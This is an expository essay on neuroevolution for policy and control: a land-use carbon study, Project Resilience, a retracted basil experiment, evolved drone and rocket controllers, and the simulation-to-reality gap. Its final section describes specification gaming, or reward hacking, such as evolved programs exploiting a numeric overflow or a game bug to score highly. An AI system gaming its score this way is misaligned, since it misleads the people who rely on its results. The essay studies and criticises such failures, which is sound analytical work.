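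The carbon figures come from BLUE (Bookkeeping of Land-Use Emissions), one of four bookkeeping models used in the annual Global Carbon Budget. BLUE assigns each kind of vegetation an amount of carbon per hectare. When land use changes, it calculates how much carbon the plants and soil will release or absorb over the following decades. Young and colleagues count the whole amount in the year of the change. A result of −18 tonnes per hectare means that the land will eventually absorb 18 tonnes more carbon in total, not 18 tonnes more each year.

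BLUE is too slow to score thousands of candidate policies, so the group ran it in advance on the land-use changes from 1850 to 2022 and trained a faster predictor on the results. The predictor therefore learned to reproduce BLUE's estimates of emissions, not measured emissions.

Each policy has two goals, to lower emissions and to change as little land as possible. Measuring the land change doesn't require a predictor. In the example above, the policy moves 10% of the cell from crops to forest, which counts as a 10% change if the cell contains no water.

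### How good is the predictor?

Young's group compared three kinds of predictor. They tested them on 2.4 million examples from 2012 to 2021, after training them on earlier years. The table gives the average error of the versions trained on worldwide data, in tonnes of carbon per hectare:

| Predictor | Western Europe | South America | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
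| Random forest | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.045 |
| Neural network | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The random forest had the smallest error worldwide, but the group chose the neural network to score the policies. A random forest averages training examples, so it can't predict effects much larger than those in its training data. When the researchers tested it on converting an entire cell from one use to another, it predicted implausibly small effects. Evolved policies often recommend large changes, so the random forest would have been unreliable for scoring them.

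The case for the neural network is weaker than Young and colleagues suggest. They say it extrapolates well to large changes, citing the fact that all three predictors generally matched BLUE on whether each complete conversion would release or absorb carbon, and on the order of the options, with forest best and crops worst. This supports the direction of the predictions, but the paper gives no error for their size.

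The group also trained predictors on single regions and tested them on the other regions and on the whole world, with less reassuring results. The neural network had a larger error than linear regression in eight of these nine comparisons. A network trained on South America had an error of 0.562 in the United States, where linear regression trained on the same data had an error of 0.061. The worldwide network was trained on every region, so it should avoid this failure. But its training data included few very large changes of the kind it had to score.

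It also greatly overestimated the carbon released by turning parts of the Sahara, Siberia and the Australian desert into cropland. The records class most of this land as primary vegetation, which policies can't change, so the mistake probably did little harm to the search.

A typical evolved policy had a predicted effect of −18 tonnes per hectare, about 360 times the predictor's average test error of 0.05 tonnes. That error was measured on changes that really happened within a year, most of them presumably small, so the error on a policy that reforests a third of a cell could be much larger.

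### What the evolved policies recommended

As in the pandemic study, the prescriptor had a fixed structure. Its 12 inputs (the eight land shares, the cell's latitude, longitude and area, and the year) fed into 16 hidden neurons and then five outputs, one for each type of land that a policy could change. This gave it 272 weights, not counting biases. The search ran for 100 generations with a population of 100 networks, and scored each network on about 390,000 historical cases.

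The researchers compared the evolved networks with two simple rules that turn land into secondary forest, up to a limit for each cell. The "Even Heuristic" takes the same proportion of every other type of land. The "Perfect Heuristic" starts with the type that releases the most carbon according to the linear regression, then moves on to the next highest. With a limit of 10%, for example, it might take all 10% from crops.

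For one comparison, they picked policies that changed almost the same amount of land:

| Method | Average share of land changed | Average predicted carbon, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Even Heuristic | 19.8% | −12 |
| Perfect Heuristic | 19.8% | −14 |
| Evolved network | 19.7% | −18 |

The researchers also compared each method's full set of trade-offs by hypervolume, the share of all possible combinations of the two goals that a set of policies matches or beats. The evolved networks scored 0.616, the Perfect Heuristic 0.566 and the Even Heuristic 0.512. The evolved networks did best at moderate amounts of land-use change, while the simple rules were slightly better at small amounts. With no limit on change, all the methods resulted in forest everywhere.

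Like the simple rules, the evolved policies mostly turned cropland into forest. They converted more cropland than the rules did and barely changed rangeland. They changed land use little in dry regions such as the Sahara, the Middle East, Central Asia and the south-western United States. The largest changes were in wetter farming regions, including the American Midwest, the Gulf of Guinea, South and Southeast Asia, continental Europe and the Pampas of South America.

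In an online demonstration, an evolved network recommended less pasture and cropland and more range and secondary forest for one cell in the United Kingdom. The recommendation would change the use of 29% of the cell's land, and the predictor estimated that this would save 26 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Users can move sliders to see the predicted effect of other mixtures.

### Would a simpler method do as well?

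Early in the study, Young and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the amount of land changed and the size of the effect on emissions. The amount of change alone accounted for 92% of the variation in the effect (R² = 0.92). If the relationship is that simple, finding good policies may not require a neural network.

An evolved network beat the Perfect Heuristic on average because it made large changes where they saved the most carbon and small ones elsewhere. The Perfect Heuristic couldn't do this because it had the same 35% limit in every cell. When the group compared the two cell by cell, the network was better on both goals in only one of 24,204 cases. The group attribute the evolved policies' advantage to nonlinear relationships that the simple rules cannot exploit, but their own analysis supports this explanation instead.

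Suppose two cells are the same size, and each hectare of new forest absorbs 100 tonnes of carbon in the wet cell and 20 in the dry one. Converting 20% of each cell to forest absorbs 20 tonnes per hectare of the wet cell and 4 per hectare of the dry one, an average of 12. Converting 40% of the wet cell and none of the dry one changes the same amount of land but absorbs an average of 20. Every relationship within a cell is linear, so the gain comes entirely from choosing where to plant forest.

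A better baseline would use the same predictor to estimate how much carbon each possible conversion saves per hectare in every cell. A program could then make the conversions in order, starting with the best in the world, until it reached the limit on total change. If the effects within each cell are linear, no policy can do better than this. If an evolved network still did better, that would be good evidence that it exploits nonlinear effects. Neither of the study's simple rules works this way, so the gap between −14 and −18 probably overstates what neuroevolution adds to ordinary optimisation.

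Evolution also relied on two networks in the first population that the researchers had trained by backpropagation, one to change nothing and one to plant as much forest as possible. When they repeated the search ten times without these two, even the pooled results included none of the policies in the half of the front with the smaller changes, which they consider the most realistic. The hypervolume barely reached that of the Perfect Heuristic. In the main run, the network that changed nothing was an ancestor of 94% of the final policies. Adding 19 more networks that imitated the Perfect Heuristic made no significant difference.

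The evolved networks are still useful because each one is a compact rule that gives an immediate answer for any cell, while a ranked list has to be recalculated when the data change. But this is only a convenience, and gradient descent could probably train a similar network.

### What the two goals leave out

The study measures cost only as the share of land changed. Changing a hectare of maize in the Midwest therefore counts the same as changing a hectare of poor pasture, although losing the maize would matter more to farmers and the people they feed. This matters because the search concentrates its changes in regions with some of the world's most productive farmland. Young and colleagues say that a more useful version would give each kind of change its own cost in each region.

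The researchers tried to protect food production by adding a third goal, to change as little cropland as possible. Some of the resulting policies beat the Perfect Heuristic on all three goals. One of them removed slightly less cropland and made up for it by removing more pasture. But pasture produces food too, so a goal that covers only crops can shift the loss from crops to milk and meat. The predictor also counts only the direct effects of a change. If demand for food stays the same, farmers might clear forest somewhere else, which would cancel some of the predicted saving.

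The cells are too large for most practical decisions. Even in Britain, where cells are smaller than at the equator, the average cell contains many farms, and the recommendation doesn't specify which fields to plant with trees. All crops count as one type, so the network can't distinguish a rice paddy from an orchard. The group acknowledge both problems and describe the system as a proof of concept.

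The carbon estimates all depend on the bookkeeping model BLUE. It assumes vegetation and soil like those of the recent past, and leaves out fires, droughts and the effects of a warmer climate on growth. If a new forest burned down after 20 years, BLUE would still count all the carbon it was expected to store. Other bookkeeping models might rank some land-use changes differently.

Even within BLUE's assumptions, the results are less certain than they could be, because Young's group report the neural predictor's scores for the evolved policies and no new run of BLUE to confirm them. Running BLUE on every candidate would take too long, but running it on the final few would take little computing time and would test whether −18 is right. The group could then add the results to the training data and evolve again, which would complete the loop that the pandemic researchers couldn't, at least in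 simulation.

The published model estimates the carbon effect of a change in land use. It does not include landowners or incentives, so people have to work out separately how to bring the change about. The University of Texas at Austin's publicity piece, *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*, goes further than the paper and states that legislators can use the tool to explore how incentives such as tax credits would alter land use.

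### Project Resilience

The land-use study was the first application of Project Resilience, a volunteer effort that grew out of the XPRIZE pandemic contest. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, hosts the project. The project's aim is to build a "public AI utility", a shared collection of data, predictors and prescriptors that anyone can use or improve. ITU's *Building a Decision Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues* lists climate change, ecological disasters, disease control and water management among the intended subjects.

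Work began in 2022. According to ITU's *Project Resilience*, one working group was to build the software, another to write data-sharing guidelines, and a third to make the platform easy to use. The planned software included a way for outsiders to submit models and a portal to compare them. The only finished product the page lists is a demonstration of the land-use tool at a summit in July 2023.

The team has since released its code, and Project Resilience has a public platform that invites data, proposals and projects for each of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Cognizant's March 2025 post *Introducing the Project Resilience Walkthrough* gives a guided tour of the platform. Cognizant's *Project Resilience* page features three projects, on land use, COVID-19 restrictions and climate policy. All three come from the same group of researchers, although the platform is meant for a global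 community, and the page doesn't name a government that has adopted any of them.

It is unclear how active ITU's side of the project is in 2026. The agency's page on the parent programme, *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*, lists no event after July 2020. One version of the page says the programme "provided" a platform for collaboration and another says it "provides" one, but the past tense is weak evidence that the programme has closed. The project's own platform is still online.

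The climate-policy project uses En-ROADS, an online simulator from the nonprofit Climate Interactive. Normally, a user sets policies such as a carbon price or support for electric transport, and the simulator projects the future temperature. With the new tool, the user instead chooses a goal, such as keeping warming below 1.5 degrees, along with preferred trade-offs, and the evolved model searches for policies that would achieve it. This extends the method to energy and transport, but only as broad national or global choices inside a simulator. The evolved networks for dosing chlorine in water pipes also ran in a simulation.

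There is one report of a government asking for recommendations. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Icelandic officials asked Miikkulainen's team in summer 2021 for advice on opening schools for the coming year. The team adapted its evolved models with Icelandic data, and the university says the recommendations helped officials set effective policies. This is better evidence of real use than Iceland's place in the XPRIZE contest. However, the account comes from Miikkulainen's own university and omits what the team recommended, what the government decided, and what it had planned to do anyway.

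### Basil under artificial light

Before the pandemic, Miikkulainen and others had tested a related method on real plants. For *Flavor-cyber-agriculture*, Johnson, Meyerson and colleagues (2019) grew basil at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and tried to find the lighting that would give it the most flavour. The plants grew in water under lamps in a closed container, where a computer controlled the conditions.

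Each "recipe" set the number of hours of light per day, the duration of ultraviolet light, and the visible light that plants use for photosynthesis. The researchers first grew basil under recipes based on existing knowledge. They measured the molecules that give basil its smell and taste, and combined 17 of them into a single score relative to plants under ordinary lighting. They then built a surrogate from these results, searched it for promising new recipes, and grew more basil to test them. After this second round, they updated the surrogate and ran a third.

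The surrogate was a formula that the researchers found by symbolic regression, which searches possible equations for one that fits the data. They used DEAP, a software toolkit for evolutionary algorithms, for the surrogate optimisation. Evolution therefore helped to search for formulas and recipes. It didn't produce a neural network, so the experiment is related to neuroevolution but isn't an example of it.

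Several of the new recipes appeared to increase the flavour molecules substantially. Most surprisingly, light for 24 hours a day gave the highest score. Heavier plants tended to have lower concentrations of flavour molecules, which suggests growers may have to choose between quantity and taste.

In October 2021, however, the journal retracted the article. The PLOS ONE Editors (2021), in *Retraction*, explain that the researchers had grown only one batch of plants under each recipe. They took leaves from four plants but mixed them before the chemical analysis. In the first and third rounds, they measured each mixture once. In the second, they analysed three samples of each mixture, which shows how consistent the laboratory work was but not how much basil varies from batch to batch. A difference in flavour between two batches could therefore have come from the lighting or from some other difference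 between the trays.

The editors' advisers also thought the article had too little data for its aims and that this was likely to lead to overfitting. Five of the six authors, including Miikkulainen, disagreed with the retraction and stood by their findings, and the journal received no reply from the sixth. Their general approach was sound. It was closer to a real test than anything in the land-use study because each round of recommendations was tried on plants, and the results could show that the surrogate was wrong. But each recipe had only one batch, so a tray that grew well by chance could skew the surrogate's predictions and lead to worse recommendations in the next round.

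Constant light may well affect basil's flavour. The review *Preharvest and postharvest techniques that optimize the shelf life of fresh basil* states that 24-hour lighting increases the plant's total mass and flavour compounds, but it also reports stunted growth, yellow or dying leaves and woody stems. The flavour score would not have counted this damage, even though a grower couldn't sell much of that basil.

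## Do evolved controllers work on real machines?

Researchers nearly always evolve controllers in a simulator, because the first candidates are bad enough to wreck a real machine. Some evolved controllers, including ones that guide a rocket and a helicopter, were tested only in simulation. Others have flown on real hardware, where they often performed differently than they had in the simulator.

### A rocket and a helicopter, both simulated

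A sounding rocket carries instruments into the upper atmosphere. Fins keep it straight but add weight and drag. In *Active Guidance for a Finless Rocket Using Neuroevolution*, Gomez and Miikkulainen (2003) evolved a network to steer a finless version of the RSX-2, an existing rocket with four engines.

Without fins, the air pushes on the rocket at a point ahead of its centre of gravity, so a slight tilt grows until the rocket tumbles. Twenty times a second, the network received the rocket's orientation, speed, altitude and engine settings, and set each engine to between 90% and 100% of full power. Differences in power between the engines turned the rocket. The network's fitness was the altitude the rocket had reached when it ran out of fuel or tilted more than five degrees from its direction of flight.

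Starting with the finless rocket failed because every random network lost control so early that selection had no useful starting point. The researchers instead evolved a network for a rocket with quarter-sized fins, which took about 600,000 simulated flights, then removed the fins and adapted the network in another 50,000 flights. They also had to score any network that kept all four engines at full power as zero, because such networks were easy to find and would have taken over the population.

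With all engines at equal power, the finless rocket went off course after 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). With guidance, it climbed about 20 miles (32 kilometres) higher than an unguided finned rocket. The Neural Networks Research Group's *Controlling a Finless Rocket Through Neuroevolution* has films of the simulated flights.

Gomez and Miikkulainen present this as evidence that their method can solve real-world control tasks, but the simulation had no wind, and they still planned to simplify the engine control before a launch. They compared the network-guided rocket with an unguided one, not with the same finless rocket under conventional guidance. The extra altitude therefore shows the value of replacing the fins with active guidance, but not that an evolved controller steers better than a conventional one.

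The helicopter results came from the Reinforcement Learning Competition. In 2008, entrants had to keep a simulated helicopter near a fixed point for ten minutes, in wind that varied between tests. The simulator used flight data from a real helicopter, the XCell Tempest. An entry based on evolved neural networks won.

Evolution had a lot of human help in that task. The competition software came with a controller that hovered poorly but never crashed, and evolution worked best when it started from that controller. Experts had also designed the network's structure, and neither NEAT nor another method that evolves structure found a better one.

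The 2009 competition made the wind more complicated. The neuroevolution entry scored highest in 19 of the 20 test runs but crashed in the other and came second overall. With a real helicopter, that crash would matter more than the 19 good flights. The simulator also reported position and speed without error, so success there doesn't show that a controller could cope with imperfect sensors.

### Drones that landed themselves

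Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested evolved networks on a real drone, a small four-rotor Parrot Bebop 2. Hagenaars, Paredes-Vallés and colleagues (2020) describe the work in *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* (micro air vehicles).

The network judged the landing from a camera that faced the ground. As a drone descends, details in the image spread apart. The rate at which they spread, called the divergence, equals the vertical speed divided by the height:

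D = V/h

Divergence is a drone's speed of descent divided by its height. A drone descending at two metres per second at a height of four metres has a divergence of 0.5 per second. At one metre, the same divergence means a speed of half a metre per second. Honeybees land by keeping divergence constant, which slows them down as they approach the surface. The network received the divergence and its rate of change, and set the thrust.

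This was a spiking network, in which each neuron keeps a running total of the pulses it receives. The total leaks away over time, and if it passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and resets. Gradient methods are hard to apply because a neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't, so the Delft group chose evolution. Spiking networks could save energy on specialised chips, but the drone ran this one on its ordinary processor.

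People fixed the network's structure, and mutation changed the weights and each neuron's settings, such as its threshold. Four populations of 100 networks evolved separately for 400 generations. NSGA-II, the algorithm used in the pandemic work, selected networks for landing quickly, getting close to the ground, touching down gently and using few pulses.

The first network that Hagenaars and colleagues chose had 20 hidden neurons. In simulation, the drone took five to six seconds to land, and most landings were smooth. The real drone landed in two to three seconds and hit the ground harder. The network's thrust commands jumped rapidly between the maximum and nearly the minimum, and the real motors couldn't follow them. This behaviour had scored well in simulation, so selection did little to remove it.

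The group then restricted the neuron settings that caused the jumps and evolved smaller networks. They compared two of these on the real drone with other controllers, recording ten landings for each:

| Controller | Average time to land | Average touchdown speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved spiking network, one hidden neuron | 2.9 s | 0.4 m/s |
| Slow proportional controller | 2.4 s | 1.0 m/s |
| Evolved spiking network, no hidden neurons | 2.2 s | 1.0 m/s |
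| Fast proportional controller | 1.9 s | 1.2 m/s |
| Earlier evolved network without spikes | 4.4 s | 0.5 m/s |

An object dropped from five centimetres lands at about 1.0 metre per second, and one dropped from less than a centimetre lands at 0.4. The network with one hidden neuron therefore landed very gently, and was faster and gentler than the earlier evolved network.

The comparison with the proportional controllers is less informative. A proportional controller changes the thrust in proportion to the difference between the measured divergence and a target. The slow one, for example, had a target of 2.5 per second and added upward acceleration of about a tenth of gravity when the divergence reached 3.5. The researchers took these settings from the evolved networks' responses instead of searching for the ones that would land the drone best, so a well-tuned proportional controller might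 have done better.

The network also controlled only part of the flight. A motion-capture system in the room handled horizontal guidance, and a conventional controller converted the network's thrust commands into motor commands. The landings started from about four metres. Even the best network became unsteady just above the ground, where divergence is more sensitive to speed. A change of 0.1 metres per second shifts it by 0.025 at four metres but by 1 at ten centimetres.

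These flights show that a tiny evolved network can control a real drone's descent under those conditions. The abstract's claim that the controllers "transfer robustly" describes only one of the three spiking networks well. With the other two, the drone often hit the ground faster.

### Why controllers get worse outside the simulator

The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller moves from simulation to a real machine. It comes partly from physics that the simulator leaves out, such as joint friction that varies with temperature and wear, or the air disturbed by a descending drone's own propellers. The Delft group needed the conventional controller between the network and the motors because of this disturbed air and unmodelled drag.

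Delay is another cause. The group's simulator used camera delays of one to four time steps, or up to about 0.13 seconds. In that time, a drone falling at two metres per second drops 26 centimetres, so the network responds to the drone's earlier height. Sensor noise can also trigger unnecessary corrections.

Selection can make all of these errors matter more, as it can with a surrogate's errors. For example, if a simulator overestimates how quickly motors respond, the highest-scoring controllers may be ones that depend on that unrealistic speed. The rapid thrust changes in the Delft experiment may have spread this way. Reinforcement learning in a simulator has the same weakness, because it also reinforces whatever scores well there.

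A more accurate simulator reduces the problem but usually runs more slowly, which matters because evolution needs many trials. Researchers have therefore also tried to evolve controllers that work on real machines despite the simulator's errors.

### Noise, random conditions and trials on the robot

In experiments with small wheeled robots in the 1990s, Nick Jakobi and colleagues found that controllers transferred best when the noise in the simulator was about as strong as the noise on the real robot. Too little noise can produce controllers that rely on details a real robot wouldn't reproduce, and too much can produce controllers that need the noise to work.

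The kind of noise also matters. Researchers at the University of Texas tested this with the harder version of double pole balancing, in which the network doesn't receive speeds. They trained a neural network to imitate the cart and poles from 500 examples, evolved controllers with that imperfect model, and then moved them to an exact simulation. They used no physical cart, but because the exact simulation stood in for reality, they knew precisely how wrong their model was.

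Every controller evolved without sensor noise failed within 50 steps, or one second, after transfer. Adding random errors of 5% to 10% to the sensor readings during evolution helped controllers last somewhat longer, but only two of the 400 transfer attempts succeeded, counting those without noise.

Next, they left the readings accurate and instead disturbed the motion of the cart and poles, shifting them slightly after each step from the positions the model predicted. With disturbances of 1.2% and the most accurate model, 91% of the controllers transferred.

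Sensor noise had favoured controllers that quickly stopped the poles from swinging in the model. The true system responded a little differently, so the same actions could make it unstable. Disturbing the motion forced each controller to recover from many positions the model would not have predicted. A small steering error rarely causes immediate failure in wheeled robots, which may explain why sensor noise had worked better for them.

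But extra noise made the search much slower. The researchers estimated that raising the disturbance from 1.2% to 1.3% would improve transfer only slightly but require three million evaluations for each controller. Many of the controllers that failed needed only small corrections. When the researchers started from those evolved with strong noise and accurate models, random changes to the weights produced a working controller after 68 trials on average. That many trials would be practical for a cart, but few people would accept them for an unstable rocket, because each one would be a flight.

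Randomised simulation applies a similar idea to the machine and its surroundings. In each generation, Hagenaars and colleagues tested every network on four landings, from heights of two, four, six and eight metres. They varied the camera delay, the sensor noise and the motors' response time, which ranged from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The simulator sometimes repeated an old camera measurement instead of providing a new one. All the networks in a generation faced the same four sets of conditions, so none could win by getting an easier test.

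The program also retested surviving networks under new conditions in the next generation, and the final candidates made 250 more simulated landings. These tests made it less likely that a network survived through luck. But the group didn't evolve networks without randomisation for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much randomisation helped. The hard landings of the 20-neuron network show that randomisation wasn't enough on its own.

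Sylvain Koos and colleagues instead made transfer itself a goal of selection. Their program runs a few candidates on the real robot and measures how far their behaviour differs from the simulation. A model uses these measurements to estimate the difference for other candidates. The search then looks for the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between a high score in simulation and a small estimated difference.

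This steers evolution towards behaviours that the simulator represents well, but it may lose good behaviours that the simulator represents badly. Somebody also has to run unproven controllers on the robot to collect the measurements. A small walking robot may fall a few times in these trials, while a large vehicle would need a cage, a tether or an empty test site.

### Keeping many different behaviours

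All these methods try to find a controller that will work on the real machine straight away. Another option is to evolve a collection of different behaviours and choose among them once the machine is running.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, selects candidates for being different. Suppose a robot has to find its way through a maze, and its score is its distance from the exit at the end of the run. A dead end right beside the exit would earn a high score, so evolution could get stuck there. Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and compares each robot's final position with those of earlier robots:

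novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k

The d's are the distances to the k nearest earlier positions. If a robot's three nearest are one, two and three metres away, its novelty is two. A robot that ends in the crowded dead end, with neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, has a novelty of 0.2. The program favours the first robot even if it is further from the exit, and exploring this way may eventually lead to the exit.

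Someone still has to choose how novelty search measures the difference between behaviours. If it counted wheel turns, the search could collect thousands of ways to drive in circles. Novelty search also doesn't require a behaviour to perform the task well.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Antoine Cully and colleagues, 2014) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects behaviours that are both varied and high-scoring. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The program first places random candidates in the cells that match their features. It then repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it and tests the result. The new candidate takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

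If the score is speed and the cell for small, light robots holds one that moves at 0.5 metres per second, a new small, light robot that reaches 0.6 replaces it. A tall, heavy robot that only reaches 0.2 can still enter its own cell, though an ordinary genetic algorithm would probably discard it. Its descendants may become fast or turn out to need some of its unusual traits. The user ends up with the best robot found for each combination of height and weight. Sorting robots by more features gives a richer collection but takes more computation, because the number of cells multiplies.

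Cully's group used MAP-Elites to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Before the robot walked, they built a collection of gaits in simulation, sorted by the share of time each leg touched the ground. Each search ran for 40 million iterations. They simulated an intact robot, so they didn't have to predict which leg might break.

After being damaged, the real robot tried a gait that had scored well in simulation and measured how fast it moved. If a gait did badly, the program lowered the speeds it predicted for similar gaits and chose a different kind to try next. If the robot had lost the use of a leg, for example, it might have to abandon gaits that put weight on that leg. The search ended when a tested gait was nearly as fast as the highest speed still predicted for any gait. The robot typically needed a few trials and found a new way to walk in under two minutes.

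The controller for these gaits was a fixed formula that moved the legs back and forth, not an evolved neural network. Evolution chose the formula's settings, such as how far each joint moved and when. The experiment is good evidence for preparing a varied collection of gaits and testing gaits from it on the damaged machine. It provides no direct evidence that evolved networks tolerate damage, although MAP-Elites can also store networks.

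The recovery also depended on the robot being able to fail safely. Trying a slow or lopsided gait wasted only a few seconds, whereas an aircraft that had lost part of a wing couldn't test several bad controllers before finding a good one.

### Does evolution prepare a controller for the unforeseen?

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson, Stanley and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for learning from evolution. They argue that machine learning mostly neglects situations that nobody could have anticipated, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risks in 1921. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six, but before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability for its invention.

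Most methods for making a controller robust require someone to anticipate what might change. A designer can vary the wind in a simulator, for example, but only if they think to include it. Lehman and colleagues argue that training heavily on the anticipated conditions can make a system more fragile, because it learns to depend on whatever stayed the same during training. They doubt that a driving system trained only in the United States would work in Britain without further training, whereas American visitors usually manage to drive there.

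The paper contrasts this with biological evolution, which has no list of expected conditions. Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water, and spread rapidly where their ancestors had never lived. The paper attributes such robustness to four features of evolution. Lineages must persist for very long periods. They keep diversifying, so there are always many ways of surviving. Each species changes the conditions for others, which creates new tests. Almost any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

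A designer can't simulate an event that never came to mind, whatever its probability. This is true even if Knight's distinction is wrong and all uncertainty is a matter of probability, as some economists, including Milton Friedman, have held.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about evolved controllers from biological evolution. Every organism faced the actual weather, disease and predators it had to survive, while a simulator tests a controller only on what its designers put in. The Delft networks evolved for 400 generations with one fixed task, a fixed structure and a chosen range of disturbances. Of the four features, they had at most a limited form of diversity. Lehman's group acknowledge that most evolutionary algorithms aren't open-ended in the way natural evolution is, and say they aren't committed to evolutionary algorithms as the solution.

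Biological evolution also achieved robustness through an enormous number of deaths and extinctions. An engineer can't release thousands of different drones over a city and keep the designs that don't crash. Even if that were acceptable, the surviving designs would have been tested only in the conditions they had already met. The paper likewise notes that a lineage that has lasted for millions of years can still die out when conditions change.

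The mussels are also a selective example, because people rarely notice the species that arrive and die out. Evolution as a whole can be robust because some lineages survive a disaster that kills most of the others, but the passengers in a vehicle need that particular vehicle to survive. Lehman and colleagues do count failing gracefully as a form of robustness. For a drone, that might mean a controlled landing, but a simulator rewards this only if someone includes the emergency and scores the response.

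Evolved controllers can sometimes handle changes that were absent from their training. In the pole-balancing experiments, controllers evolved with strong disturbances withstood sudden pushes averaging over five newtons, more than half the greatest force they could apply. They also coped when the researchers lengthened the short pole by up to 57% on average. However, robustness rose with the amount of noise in the simulation, and reinforcement learning can use the same noise. To find out whether evolution adds anything, researchers could train controllers by both methods in the same simulator, with equal computation and the same disturbances. A separate team would then test both sets on real machines, using new faults that it chose and kept secret from the designers.

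## Why can an evolved network score well and still do the wrong thing?

The program selects networks for high scores, but a high score can be misleading. The score may leave out something people care about. The simulator may have a flaw that a network can exploit. If a surrogate model is used in place of the real world, its predictions may be wrong for the policies that the search favours.

To find the cause, developers can run the network in the real world and calculate the same score there. If the real score is high but the result is still unacceptable, the score was badly chosen. If the real score is much lower, the simulator or surrogate was wrong, either because it had a specific flaw or because of the general inaccuracy that causes the reality gap.

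### When the score leaves something out

Specification gaming means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Papers on language models usually call it reward hacking. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered examples from evolutionary computing in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could travel over land. Their bodies were made of connected blocks and controlled by small neural networks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults to get further. Falling is fast, and a tall body probably takes fewer lucky mutations than a working gait. The fault was in the score, which rewarded speed when Sims wanted walking. The simulated physics was fine, since a real tower falls over too. Sims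 solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

Changing the score to close one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The new winners scored nearly ten times higher, still without jumping. They had a large head on a long pole and toppled head first, so that the foot swung into the air.

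Policy scores have similar gaps, which even a perfect predictor would not fix. The land-use score counted a hectare of prime farmland the same as a hectare of poor pasture. The pandemic scores did not penalize changing the rules every week, which made alternating closures seem less disruptive than they were.

### When the simulator has a flaw that pays

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created a simulated force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a very gentle landing, but a real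 aircraft would have suffered the full force.

A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train networks on Atari games, with the game's points as the score. In Q\*bert, one network completed the first level in an unusual sequence. The platforms then blinked, and the game kept awarding points without moving on to the next level. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

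Neural networks controlled Sims's creatures and played Q\*bert. The account of Feldt's braking software does not mention a neural network, but one that exploited the same flaw would also have scored well.

Feldt became suspicious because the solutions were too good and came too early. A flaw that added 5% to the score would have been much harder to notice.

These stories can't show how often specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions, so there is no count of the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. They think a badly specified score is probably the most common source of surprise, and suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur. Published papers don't provide a rate either, because they usually report only the final successful runs.

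### Why the winner looks better than it is

A surrogate can mislead the search even if its errors are small and average to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse*, an article on decision analysis. Each estimate is the true value of an option plus an error. Choosing the highest estimate favours options with positive errors, so on average the chosen option is worse than estimated.

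Suppose a search compares 10,000 equally good policies, and the surrogate's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. Only one draw in 10,000 from a bell curve falls more than 3.7 standard deviations above the middle. The highest of 10,000 draws is, on average, slightly further out, at 3.85. The apparent best policy therefore looks better than it is by about

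3.85 × 5 ≈ 19 units

The bias grows slowly with the number of policies. The best of 100 would score about 13 units too high, and the best of a million about 24.

It shrinks if some policies really are better than others, because the winner then owes part of its lead to merit. Let the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ (tau). The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + 25), and error accounts for an average of 25/(τ² + 25) of the winner's lead over the typical policy. This gives

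bias ≈ 3.85 × 25/√(τ² + 25)

| Spread of true values (τ) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 0 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 43.0 | 34.4 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 74.7 | 4.7 |

Picking the top scorer is still sensible here. With τ at 10, its true lead of 34.4 is close to the truly best policy's 38.5. But it would be a mistake to treat the top scorer's apparent lead of 43 as its true lead.

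The bias can persist even when the options differ fairly clearly. For three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 as the gap between the true values widens to 1, 2 and 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected a simulation error in the original article that had made the disappointment shrink much too quickly.

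Errors that all policies share don't affect which policy is chosen. If the surrogate overrates every policy by 10 units, their ranking stays the same. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the selection bias in the example with equally good policies halves, to about 10 units. But the shared error remains in the forecast and could be large.

An evolutionary search can find smaller or larger errors than the calculation suggests. The pandemic search scored roughly 26,000 networks, but parents and offspring behave alike, so it had far fewer independent chances to find a lucky error. But it also kept trying small variations of networks that had scored well, which can lead to a large error that random sampling would miss.

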